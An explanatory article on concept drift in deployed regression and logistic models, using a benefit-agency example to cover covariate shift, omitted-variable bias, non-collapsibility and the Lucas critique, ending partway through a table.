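# Concept drift in deployed decision models: how new factors and policy changes invalidate regression coefficients

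## What does a deployed regression model assume about the world?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the facts a predictive model uses and the outcome it predicts. It matters wherever an organisation fits a model once and then keeps using it. Courts use such models to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing, and lenders use them to estimate the risk of default. Many of these models are regressions, which are formulas whose weights an analyst estimated from past cases. The weights stay fixed while laws, labour markets and medical practice change, so a formula that once predicted well can start to predict badly.

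The term "concept drift" comes from machine learning, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) credits it to Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger. Their paper *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) gives the example of weather signs that stop predicting rain after a volcanic eruption. It also notes that a failed prediction may be either noise or the first sign of drift, a difficulty that persists in the field.

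### From coefficients to a decision

Take an agency that pays unemployment benefit and has too few places on its job-search courses. It wants to offer them to the people who would otherwise stay on benefit longest, so on the day of each claim it predicts how many weeks the claimant will draw. (The numbers here are invented, though employment services have run real models of this kind.) An analyst takes the records of past claimants and fits a linear regression:

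predicted weeks = 8 + 0.5 × years in the last job + 0.1 × age + 3 × (1 if the last job was in a shrinking industry, otherwise 0)

The inputs are years, age and industry, and the outcome is weeks on benefit. The coefficients are 0.5, 0.1 and 3, and the intercept is 8. The usual fitting method, least squares, minimizes the average squared gap between predicted and actual weeks. A 50-year-old with 12 years in a shrinking industry has a predicted 8 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 22 weeks on benefit. A 30-year-old with two years in a growing industry has a predicted 12.

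The coefficient of 0.5 means that if two claimants have the same age and kind of industry but one spent a year longer in their last job, their predictions differ by half a week. This is what "other inputs held fixed" means. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, show that the same number can be found by predicting both years in the last job and weeks on benefit from age and industry, then subtracting each prediction from the actual value. Regressing the leftover weeks on the leftover years gives a slope of exactly 0.5. The coefficient therefore depends on the whole list of inputs, and would generally be different if the model left out age.

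Many textbooks describe a coefficient as the change in the outcome when somebody changes the input. Wasserman (2014), in *Discussion*, a comment on another statistics paper, calls this incorrect because the coefficient gives only the change in the prediction.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a claimant exhausts the benefit (draws it until it runs out), the analyst would use logistic regression, in which the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds. With years in the last job as the only input, the formula might be log(p / (1 − p)) = −2 + 0.1 × years, where p is the probability of exhaustion. Ten years then gives a probability of 27% and twenty years gives 50%. Each further year multiplies the odds by about 1.105, but the change in probability depends on the claimant's starting probability.

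The agency needs a threshold to turn either kind of score into a decision. It could refer everyone whose predicted stay is above 20 weeks, or fill its 200 places from the top of the list. The choice matters a good deal once the world changes.

### What has to stay the same

The analyst fitted the model to claims that had ended, and the agency applies it to claims that have just begun. Chernozhukov and colleagues state that, for this to be legitimate with a linear rule, the new cases must come from the same population as the old ones. The core of that condition is that P(Y|X), the distribution of the outcome Y among people with given inputs X, is the same in use as in the training data, so new claimants must tend to fare as past claimants with the same inputs did.

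Concept drift is the failure of this assumption, when P(Y|X) changes over time. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of people who turn up, while P(Y|X) stays the same. The base rate is P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) applies "concept drift" more broadly, to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, and calls a change in P(Y|X) "class drift". The narrower sense, which *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) also adopts, is more useful for regression because it picks out the changes that alter the right prediction for a person whose inputs stay the same.

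Suppose half of the agency's past claimants had long tenure (ten years or more in their last job), and 50% of those long-tenure claimants exhausted their benefit, compared with 20% of the rest.

| Situation | Share with long tenure | Exhaustion, short tenure | Exhaustion, long tenure | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
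| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 50% | 44% |
| Base-rate change, same tenure mix within each outcome | 55% | 32% | 65% | 50% |
| Concept drift with a steady base rate | 50% | 30% | 40% | 35% |

In the concept drift row, employers have become keener to hire experienced workers, so the old prediction of 50% for long-tenure claimants is 20 points too high. In the covariate shift row, a large plant has closed and its long-serving staff have all claimed at once. More people exhaust their benefit, but both old predictions are still right. Dasari found a similar pattern in 590,000 transactions used for fraud detection, where 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted between the earlier and later halves with no consistent loss of accuracy.

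A change in the base rate, P(Y), is harder to interpret. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. In the special case in the fourth row, a recession raises exhaustion from 35% to 50%, but the mix of tenures stays the same both among people who exhaust their benefit and among those who don't. The odds of exhaustion therefore rise by the same factor, about 1.86, in both tenure groups. In a logistic regression, the coefficients would still be right and only the intercept would be wrong. Monitoring only the base rate can also miss drift. In the last row, both predictions are wrong by ten percentage points even though the base rate has not changed.

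### A straight line through a curved relation

Covariate shift is harmless only if the model has the right shape for the relation. Suppose that expected weeks on benefit follow 10 + 0.05 × years², so each extra year adds more than the one before, but the agency fits a straight line. If its training claimants had 0, 5 and 10 years in equal numbers, their expected weeks were 10, 11.25 and 15, and the least-squares slope is 0.5. Later claimants have 10, 15 and 20 years. Their expected weeks are 15, 21.25 and 30, and a line fitted to them has a slope of 1.5.

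The coefficient has tripled, even though the expected outcome for any given number of years is the same as before. The old regression line predicts just under 20 weeks for a worker with 20 years, who can expect 30 weeks.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that, among populations with the same average outcome at every value of the inputs, least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the point to other types of regression, including logistic regression. The training data may not reveal the nonlinearity, because a curve can look straight over a narrow range of inputs.

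Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe an industry in which men's and women's incomes follow the same curve in education, but the two groups have different levels of education. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find two different slopes and may conclude that education pays differently for women. Anyone who refits a model on new data and compares coefficients can make the same mistake, because a coefficient can change when only the distribution of the inputs has changed, so the change alone does not prove concept drift.

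### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift is sudden when, for example, a new rule on the length of benefit takes effect on 1 July and the relation changes from one week's claims to the next. The date is a structural break, and the stable period on either side of it is a regime. The term "sudden" is relative, because Webb and colleagues define it by a maximum duration that the analyst has to choose. A six-week change is sudden enough for a model that the agency refits once a year.

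Gradual drift can refer to two different processes. Local offices may adopt a new interview practice one after another, so that each month's claims mix the old relation with a growing share of the new one. Or the extra weeks associated with long tenure may shrink a little every year. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "gradual" only for the mixture and calls the second process "incremental". The distinction has some practical use, because under gradual drift the old model is still right for the offices that have not changed, while under incremental drift it is slightly wrong for everybody.

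In recurring drift, an earlier relation between inputs and outcome returns. Construction firms lay people off in December and rehire them in spring, however long they had worked there, so tenure may be a weaker predictor in winter. Webb and colleagues count such cycles as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not, because it treats a predictable season as part of the concept. Checking whether the inputs include the month of the claim seems to resolve much of the dispute. P(Y|X) can be stable if they do, but the same claims show drift every year if they don't.

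### Right order, wrong probabilities

Drift can damage a model's discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases. It is usually measured by the AUC, which considers all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, and is the share of pairs in which the person with the outcome got the higher prediction. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the people who get a prediction of 30% have the outcome.

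Suppose a model gives two of ten claimants a 70% probability of exhausting their benefit and the other eight 60%, and only the first two exhaust it. In all 16 pairs of a claimant who exhausted the benefit and one who did not, the first has the higher probability, so the AUC is 1. But the observed rates in the two groups were 100% and 0%, not 70% and 60%, and the probabilities add up to 6.2 expected exhaustions when only 2 occurred. If the agency has two places and fills them with the highest-ranked claimants, it chooses the right people, but if it refers everyone above 50%, it refers all ten.

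(Ten people are far too few to judge a real model. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, pass on a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.)

The same thing happened in a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients, cited by Van Calster and colleagues. The models had nearly the same AUC (0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

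The calibration intercept and slope measure the most common faults in a model's predictions. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value suggests that the model overestimates risk. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A model of coronary artery disease built on patients from 18 centres had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when other researchers tested it in Innsbruck. It overestimated risk there even though the disease was more common among the Innsbruck patients (44%) than in the original data (31%).

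A recession that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor makes the model's predicted probabilities wrong but leaves its ranking intact. If the correct coefficient for years in the last job changes while the one for age does not, the correct order of claimants changes, so the ranking becomes less accurate too. Calibration can also be poor without drift, because a model with too many inputs for its data gives overly extreme predictions from its first day in use.

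### Three senses of "wrong"

Someone at the agency who complains that the 0.5 is wrong could have any of three things in mind.

A coefficient of 0.5 may predict poorly now because it was the best fit for claimants some years ago, whereas the best fit for today's claimants would be 0.2. Concept drift can cause this change, as can covariate shift when the relation is curved.

A critic may also object that 0.5 is not the effect of tenure on time out of work. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the difference between an association and an effect with 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon. Price and sales (which they judged from sales rank) had almost no association, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.008 to 0.050 for the slope on logarithmic scales. That slope is fine for describing which cars sell, but using it to forecast what happens when a seller raises a price would be a bad mistake. Well-known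 brands both cost more and sell better, which can hide the sales that a higher price loses.

Finally, 0.5 may be a noisy estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the typical error of a fitted linear rule grows with the square root of the number of inputs divided by the number of cases, so four times the data roughly halves it. Having few cases per input also inflates the apparent fit. A regression with half as many inputs as cases will appear to account for about half of the variation in the outcome even if the inputs are unrelated to it. More records from the same period reduce the noise, but if a coefficient is out of date, they only make the estimate of its outdated value more precise.

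These faults do not always occur together. A coefficient can be precise and useful for prediction but far from the true causal effect, and an agency that only ranks people may never notice. According to *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019), any coefficient in such a model could be a true causal effect, an association caused by something the model does not control for, or a combination of the two. Part of the coefficient of 0.5 may reflect a factor the agency never recorded, such as how many employers are left in the claimant's town. The prediction holds up as long as that factor stays correlated with years in the last job.

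## Why does a factor missing from the model make its coefficients unstable?

When the relationship between tenure and an unrecorded factor strengthens or weakens, the right coefficient for tenure also changes, even if tenure's own effect stays the same. In linear regression, a short formula gives the size of the change.

### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose that weeks on benefit, y, depend on years in the last job, x, and on an index z of how outdated the claimant's skills are:

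y = βx + γz + error

The error is uncorrelated with x and z. Constants are omitted because they do not affect the slopes. β is the number of extra weeks for each year of tenure among people with equally outdated skills, and γ is the number of extra weeks for each point on the index among people with the same tenure.

The agency has no record of skills, so its analyst regresses y on x alone. But long-serving workers tend to have more outdated skills, and a regression of z on x would give

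z = δx + remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with x. Putting this into the first equation gives

y = (β + γδ)x + (γ × remainder + error)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x, so with enough data the analyst's coefficient will be close to β + γδ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the result to a 1938 paper by William Cochran, and a special case of it to Ronald Fisher's work of 1925. Econometricians call γδ the omitted-variable bias.

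Let β = 0.4, γ = 6 and δ = 0.1. Ten more years of tenure add an expected 4 weeks directly. A worker with those extra years also has skills that are one point more outdated on average, which adds 6 weeks, so the fitted coefficient is 1.0 week per year. Suppose a law then funds retraining for long-serving workers, and δ falls to 0.02. The same ten-year difference in tenure now comes with skills only 0.2 points more outdated on average, which adds 1.2 weeks, so the correct coefficient is 0.52. The old model still predicts 10 extra weeks for ten more years of tenure, but the correct figure is 5.2.

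Other changes could have had the same result:

| Situation | β | γ | δ | Right coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.4 | 6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Long-serving workers retrain | 0.4 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Employers care less about current skills | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Employers start to favour long service | −0.08 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

An analyst who has data only on tenure and weeks on benefit cannot use the slope to tell the last three rows apart. δ can also change without a change in the law, because it describes the current claimants. If a plant that trained its staff every year closes, its long-serving workers will lower δ when they start claiming, even though nobody's skills have changed.

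A change in z that is unrelated to tenure makes only the intercept wrong. For example, if retraining lowered everyone's index by half a point, all claims would be 3 weeks shorter on average.

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that, with several inputs, δ is the coefficient on x in a regression of z on all the recorded inputs. Leaving out skills can therefore distort the coefficients for age and industry as well. When an analyst adds an input, the same arithmetic applies in reverse: each old coefficient falls by the new input's coefficient times the slope that links the new input to the old one. *A Regression-Based Framework* (Gong and Li, 2026) derives this rule for forecasts of a series from its own past values. Here, adding skills changes the coefficient from 1.0 to 1.0 − 6 × 0.1 = 0.4.

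The slope δ can also change when no causal effect does. Suppose a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both an input and the outcome, raises x and y one for one, and x also varies for other reasons. If half of the variance in x comes from the confounder, the fitted coefficient is β + 0.5. If the confounder's variance then triples, it accounts for three quarters of the variance in x, and the right coefficient becomes β + 0.75. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang, 2026) proves a general version of this result for many inputs and several hidden factors. It also shows that P(Y|X) itself changes when the variables are normally distributed, so the change in the coefficient is not just a result of fitting a straight line to a curve.

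One standard remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues point out that this does not work here. In the example, past claimants with 20 years of tenure have the skills of people who never retrained, however much weight the analyst gives them.

### What the discovery of a factor shows

Suppose that, before the retraining law, a researcher finds that outdated skills lengthen claims. The coefficient of 1.0 is still right for prediction, although someone at the agency might conclude from this finding that it should be 0.4. Among people with a given tenure, the model's predictions are correct on average as long as β, γ and δ stay the same.

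Leaving out skills does make the agency's predictions less accurate. Suppose that among people with equal tenure, the skills index has a standard deviation of 0.5, and everything else the model misses has a standard deviation of 4 weeks. Differences in skills then contribute 6 × 0.5 = 3 weeks, and the two sources combine to √(3² + 4²) = 5 weeks. Recording skills would reduce the typical error from 5 weeks to 4.

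Putting 0.4 into the model without adding skills would make its predictions worse. It would predict 4 extra weeks for ten more years of tenure, when the correct number was 10. The 0.4 is the causal effect of tenure, meaning how much longer this claim would last if only tenure were different, provided no other factor is missing.

The discovery is useful mainly as a warning that 0.6 of the agency's coefficient depends on a link between tenure and skills, and that training programmes can weaken that link. If the link vanished, the right coefficient would be 0.4.

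Some factors count as new because they hardly varied when the analyst collected the data. If all past claimants had equally current skills, δ was zero and the fitted coefficient was 0.4. A new technology that makes long-serving workers' skills outdated could then raise the right coefficient to 1.0. No study of the old records would have revealed γ, because all the claimants in them had the same z.

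### Factors that change the effect of an input

An omitted factor can also alter a coefficient without being correlated with the input. Suppose a year of tenure adds 0.2 weeks in towns where employers are hiring and 1.0 week in towns where they aren't, and tenure is equally long in both. If a quarter of claimants live in towns without hiring, the fitted coefficient is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4. If a recession raises that share to three quarters, the right coefficient doubles to 0.8, although the effect of tenure within each kind of town hasn't changed. Statisticians call this an interaction between tenure and the state of the local labour market.

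*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) gives a medical example in which a person gets a disease only if they have both an unmeasured cause U and either a genetic marker or an alternative cause V. All three occur independently, so the risk for people with the marker equals the share of the population with U, and the risk for people without it equals that share multiplied by the share with V.

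| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Share with U | 30% | 40% |
| Share with V | 15% | 20% |
| Risk with the marker | 30% | 40% |
| Risk without the marker | 4.5% | 8% |

(The frequency of the marker and the overall risk roughly match those for a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, but the shares with U and V are only illustrative.) The biology is the same in both populations, yet a risk formula from the first is wrong in the second. Whether the marker is a stronger predictor in the second population depends on the scale. The difference in risk between people with and without the marker rises from 25.5 to 32 percentage points, but the odds ratio (the odds with the marker divided by the odds without it) falls from 9.1 to 7.7. So a linear regression on the marker would have a larger coefficient in the second population, and a logistic regression would have a smaller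 one.

### Non-collapsibility in logistic regression

In a linear regression, adding a factor that is uncorrelated with the existing inputs leaves their coefficients alone. Logistic regression lacks this property. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives a small example of a trial with two groups of patients:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
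|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with the intervention | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Deaths in the control arm | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| Difference in risk | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |

Half of each group received the intervention, so receiving it is unrelated to group. The difference in risk is the same in each group and overall. But the odds ratio is 9 in both groups and 5.4 when the analyst pools them. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible for this reason. Since a logistic coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the coefficient for the intervention is 1.69 in a model without group and 2.20 in a model with it.

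Omitting a factor changes a logistic model's coefficients because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1 to keep probabilities in range. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, illustrate this with a randomized treatment that multiplies everyone's odds by 10 and a separate characteristic that varies evenly from −10 to 10. The treatment raises the probability of the outcome from 4.7% to 33.2% when the characteristic is −3, but only from 88.1% to 98.7% when it is 2. Many people are so close to either end of the curve that the treatment barely changes their probability, so averaging the probabilities over everyone before comparing the odds gives an odds ratio of only about 1.6.

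This makes it risky to judge an omitted factor by how much a coefficient changes when an analyst adds the factor. Medical researchers often treat a change of more than 10% as a sign of confounding. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, tested that rule on simulated data, running 1,372 combinations of effect sizes and sample sizes 1,000 times each. The change in the coefficient could overstate or understate the confounding. In some cases confounding and non-collapsibility cancelled out, so the coefficient did not change even though the added factors were confounders.

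So if the agency adds skills to a logistic model of benefit exhaustion and the coefficient for tenure changes, the old coefficient may not have included any effect of skills. Both models can be well calibrated. In the trial example, the model without group correctly gives 70% for treated patients as a whole, and the model with group correctly gives 90% for treated patients in one group and 50% for those in the other.

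Non-collapsibility can also cause real drift, because the pooled odds ratio depends on how much people differ in the omitted factor. Suppose the trial's two groups are replaced by patients who all have the same control-arm odds, 1 to 3, which is midway between the groups on the logarithmic scale. The intervention still multiplies the odds by 9, so the risk is now 75% with it and 25% without it. The correct odds ratio for a model that omits group has therefore risen from 5.4 to 9. Despite this large rise, the old predictions of 70% and 30% are each wrong by only five percentage points.

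Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues (2026), in *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation*, simulated a gradual change in a missing factor. They randomized a treatment at five time points and fixed its true logistic coefficient at 1 (an odds ratio of 2.72), but made the remaining patients increasingly alike in an unmeasured factor such as frailty. Across 100 datasets of 10,000 patients, the odds ratio from a model without frailty rose steadily towards 2.72. When they used a continuous outcome and linear regression instead, the estimate remained stable.

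A similar trend appears in real intensive-care data, where the odds ratio was 1.68 at one visit and 5.7 at the next. This evidence is weaker because the treatment was not randomized and its true effect may have differed between the visits.

The same property also affects a common repair. If a logistic model predicts too many outcomes overall, an analyst can multiply all its predicted odds by the same number, which changes the intercept. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) gives an example with two equally large groups, whose true risks are 10% and 50% and whose predicted risks are 14.3% and 60%. A multiplier of 0.667 corrects both predictions. But an analyst who calculates the multiplier from the average predicted risk (37.1%) and the average observed risk (30%) gets 0.725, which leaves both predictions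 too high. In the paper's test of a lung-disease model on 571 patients, this shortcut gave 0.403 when the correct multiplier was 0.358. Estimating the multiplier from individual predictions and outcomes avoids the problem.

### An experiment with a missing input

All these cases follow from one identity, which holds for any kind of model. The probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs is an average over the omitted factor:

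P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), summed over all values of z

Suppose 80% of 40-year-olds with a degree have a job, compared with 50% of those without one. In a place where 20% of 40-year-olds have degrees, the probability of employment at that age is 56%. In a place where 40% have degrees, it is 62%. A model with age as its only input would need different predictions in the two places, even though employers treat graduates the same way in both.

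Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created this situation using US census data from 2018. They trained a model on West Virginians to predict whether a person had a job, and deliberately left education out of the inputs. They then applied the model in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Its accuracy was 70% on West Virginians it had not seen in training and 61% on Marylanders.

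Cai and colleagues split the loss in accuracy into parts by comparing error rates among people whose recorded inputs were common in both West Virginia and Maryland. The change in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, accounted for 6.29 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1. Differences in the mix of inputs accounted for another 0.78 and 1.35 points, neither much larger than its standard error. When they trained a new model in West Virginia with education included, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

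The experimenters knew which factor was missing because they had removed it. Someone who didn't know would have taken the result for ordinary concept drift and might have paid for new Maryland data, when adding one column to the old data was enough.

The experiment covers only one pair of states and compares places rather than years. Its model was a random forest (an average of many small decision trees), so it provides no direct evidence about coefficients. It also doesn't prove that education caused all of the 6.29 points, because the two states differ in other ways. Education would probably improve predictions even where nothing had shifted, so part of the recovery to 70% may come from having a more informative model.

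### Are hidden confounders usually to blame?

*When Shift Happens - Confounding Is to Blame* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader claim that hidden confounders explain why P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X) so often shift together.

If a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, a change in its distribution can shift the inputs and the outcome together. In one simulation, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope because the hidden factor differs between environments. Adding a recorded variable that partly reflects the hidden factor improves the predictions.

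Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight real-world datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission, food stamps and income. They used mutual information, which is zero when the quantity in question is statistically independent of the environment (a US state, for example). All the values were significantly above zero, which they take to indicate hidden confounding.

Hidden confounding can make the inputs and the outcome shift at the same time, but so can two unrelated changes or a new way of recording the data, so simultaneous shifts alone don't show that confounding is the cause. Statistical significance adds little evidence, because in random subsets of 40,000 cases even a trivial difference will be significant.

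Some of the numbers also cannot be right. For seven of the eight datasets, the reported shift in P(Y|X) is between 1.88 and 2.13, but the environment cannot provide more than one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome. The paper's proofs also imply that the shift in P(X) plus the shift in P(Y|X) must equal the shift in P(Y) plus the shift in P(X|Y), since both sums measure the total shift in inputs and outcome together. For hospital readmission, the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18. The other three measures imply that the shift in P(Y|X) was between 0.02 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. There may well have been concept drift in these data, but far less than the paper reports.

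The same identity limits the main theorem, from which Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each environment. When the inputs cause the outcome, the proof rests on the assumptions that P(X|Y) shifts at least as much as P(X), and that P(Y|X) shifts at most as much as P(Y). By the identity, the shift in P(X|Y) minus the shift in P(X) must equal the shift in P(Y|X) minus the shift in P(Y), so both assumptions can hold only if both differences are zero. The theorem therefore covers only this special case of hidden confounding.

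Their results on accuracy are more useful. They compared models that used only clearly causal inputs with models that used more of the available inputs. For XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, average accuracy in new environments rose from 69.9% with the causal inputs to 76.7% with a wider set and 77.0% with all inputs. Moving from the causal inputs to the wider set improved accuracy for all five methods they tried, but adding the remaining inputs lowered it for three of them. The extra inputs may have helped because they reflected hidden confounders. XGBoost's accuracy also rose in the original environments, from 81.2% to 85.2%, so the extra inputs may also have helped simply because they carried more information about the outcome.

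Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suggest candidate confounders. For food stamps, its suggestions included each state's economic policies. But states also have different eligibility rules, as the paper notes, so two identical households can get different decisions in different states. If those rules count as a hidden confounder, so does almost any cause of drift. A better test would be to measure the suspected factor, add it to the inputs and check whether P(Y|X) still differs between environments.

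## How does a change of law or policy alter the coefficients?

When a state changes its eligibility rules for food stamps, the correct prediction for a household changes even if its recorded income and size stay the same. Such a change is easier to date than most drift because a law has an effective date. Its effect on a model's coefficients is harder to work out, because people adjust to the law and officials change what they record, and either can happen before that date or long after it.

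### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in models of whole economies. By the early 1970s they were using large sets of regressions both to forecast spending, investment and prices and to compare possible policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted the forecasts but argued that the policy comparisons were invalid. The coefficients summarise the decisions of consumers and firms, who act on the taxes, prices and incomes they expect. A new policy changes their expectations and therefore their decisions, so coefficients estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

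Lucas credits a 1953 essay by Jacob Marschak for the argument, and Ragnar Frisch had argued along similar lines in 1938. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) gives the example of a driver who measures a car's top speed at each throttle position on a flat, dry road. The table is accurate enough to use while driving, but it may fail as soon as some part of the car changes. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change.

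The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a later remark by Haavelmo that comes close to the modern definition of concept drift. He suggested that a parameter β, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may carry over to a new economic regime. Another speaker found this unclear, since β seemed to be simply the slope of that expected value. The two differ in the example of tenure and outdated skills, where the retraining law left β at 0.4 weeks per year of tenure but lowered the slope of expected weeks on tenure from 1.0 to 0.52.

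Lucas worked through three examples, on consumption, investment and inflation. The inflation example is the most useful here because it separates the intercept from the slope. In past data, output was high when inflation was high, and many economists concluded that a government could raise output by accepting more inflation.

Imagine sellers in many separate markets who see the price of their own good but not the general price level. A higher price is a reason to produce more only if other prices have not risen as well. In logarithms, the price in market i is

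p_i = p + z_i

where p is the general price level and z_i is specific to that market. Sellers expect p to equal p̄, give or take an error with variance σ². The local part z_i has mean 0 and variance τ². The best estimate of the general price level that a seller can make is then

(1 − θ)p_i + θp̄, where θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose sellers raise output above its normal level by b times the gap between their own price and this estimate. That gap is θ(p_i − p̄), and the local parts cancel out across many markets, so total output is above normal by θb(p − p̄). If prices rise by π a year on average and sellers know it, then p̄ is last year's price level plus π, and

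output above normal = θb × inflation − θbπ

An analyst who regresses output on inflation gets a slope of θb and an intercept of −θbπ. If b = 2, σ² = τ² (so θ = 0.5), and average inflation π is 2%, the slope is 1 and the intercept is −2. The regression then predicts that output will be 3% above normal when inflation is 5%. This is correct for an occasional year of 5% inflation. But if the government makes 5% the usual rate and sellers come to expect it, the intercept falls to −5 and average output is normal.

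The slope is still 1 in that case, but it changes if inflation becomes more erratic. If σ² triples, sellers attribute more of each price rise to general inflation, so θ falls to 0.25 and the slope halves. Changing the policy's average level therefore moved only the intercept, while making the policy less predictable moved the slope too.

When a run of recent errors had the same sign, forecasters of the time corrected the intercept by shifting it by the average error. Lucas notes that the published Wharton model forecast less well without such adjustments, and he thought them sensible for short-term forecasting. But they correct an error only after it has appeared, so they cannot help a government predict what a new policy will do.

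His investment example shows how large the error could be. When a government offers a tax credit for buying equipment, firms' response depends on how long they think it will last, because a temporary credit is a reason to buy now. In Lucas's model the response is proportional to

1 + r + (n − s)(1 − d)

where r is the cost of capital, d is the yearly rate of depreciation, s is the chance that a credit now in force stays for another year, and n is the chance that the government introduces one next year if there is none now. Earlier estimates had in effect assumed a permanent credit (s = 1, n = 0). With r = 0.14 and d = 0.15, this gives 0.29. A credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one (s = 0, n = 0.2) gives 1.31, a response about 4.5 times as large. Lucas offers this only as an order of magnitude, and expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if firms took more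 than a year to adjust.

All of this depends on people knowing the policy. If officials change their practice without announcing it, people find out gradually, and Lucas thought nobody could then forecast how the coefficients would move. For announced rules, he proposed estimating how the coefficients depend on the policy.

### How far did coefficients move in practice?

Economists largely accept the logic of the Lucas critique but disagree about how much it matters in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the articles citing Lucas in a large citation index and found virtually no empirical support for the critique in them. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some models with explicit expectations, which economists built in response to Lucas, may be less stable than models that use only past values.

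*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) tries to explain why regressions looked stable even though the Federal Reserve had changed how it set interest rates. Part of the explanation is that the coefficients change less when people are less forward-looking. In a simple model with moderately forward-looking people, if the central bank responds much more strongly to inflation, the coefficient linking output to its own previous value falls only from 0.92 to 0.91. With very forward-looking people, the same policy change lowers it from 0.65 to 0.43.

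Rudebusch then simulated economies based on US estimates. Each sample had 120 quarters under an old interest-rate rule and 120 under a new one, and he drew 5,000 samples for each combination of model and rules. He fitted ordinary regressions on past values and applied the Chow test, which checks whether coefficients are equal before and after a known date. When the coefficients are equal, the test still reports a change about 5% of the time. In samples with forward-looking people, the coefficients always changed, but the typical detection rate was about 6% and the highest was 15.8%. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45%.

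Rudebusch concludes that the changes were economically modest too, but that depends on what the model is used for. In one of his simulated economies, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under an old rule and 0.73 under a new one. The difference matters little for a forecast of the next quarter. But if output is held fixed, a one-point burst of inflation adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.90) = 10 points over all quarters with the first set of coefficients, and only 3.7 with the second. This fits Lucas's distinction between forecasting the near future and judging a policy.

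In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) object that the standard Chow test assumes a regression's errors have the same variance before and after the break. A policy that calms the economy also makes the errors smaller, and in their simulations this hid real changes in the coefficients. After allowing for the change in variance, they found that the Lucas critique mattered both in simulated data and in US data around the change in monetary policy of the early 1980s.

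The early surveys are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the tests could have missed a break. Even so, as Rudebusch's result illustrates, a policy change does not by itself make a fitted model useless, and for short-term prediction the damage may be too small to notice.

### Five ways a law can move a coefficient

Lucas described how a policy changes people's behaviour by changing their expectations. A law can also alter the coefficients when nobody's expectations change, by changing what counts as the outcome, how staff record an input, who enters the system, or what services people receive.

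For a 40-year-old from a growing industry, the benefit agency's original formula reduces to 12 + 0.5 × years in the last job. The table gives a hypothetical example of each kind of change and the formula that would be correct after it.

| What changes | Example | Intercept | Coefficient for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training data | 12 | 0.5 |
| Behaviour | Each year of tenure earns another week of entitlement | 12 | 0.7 |
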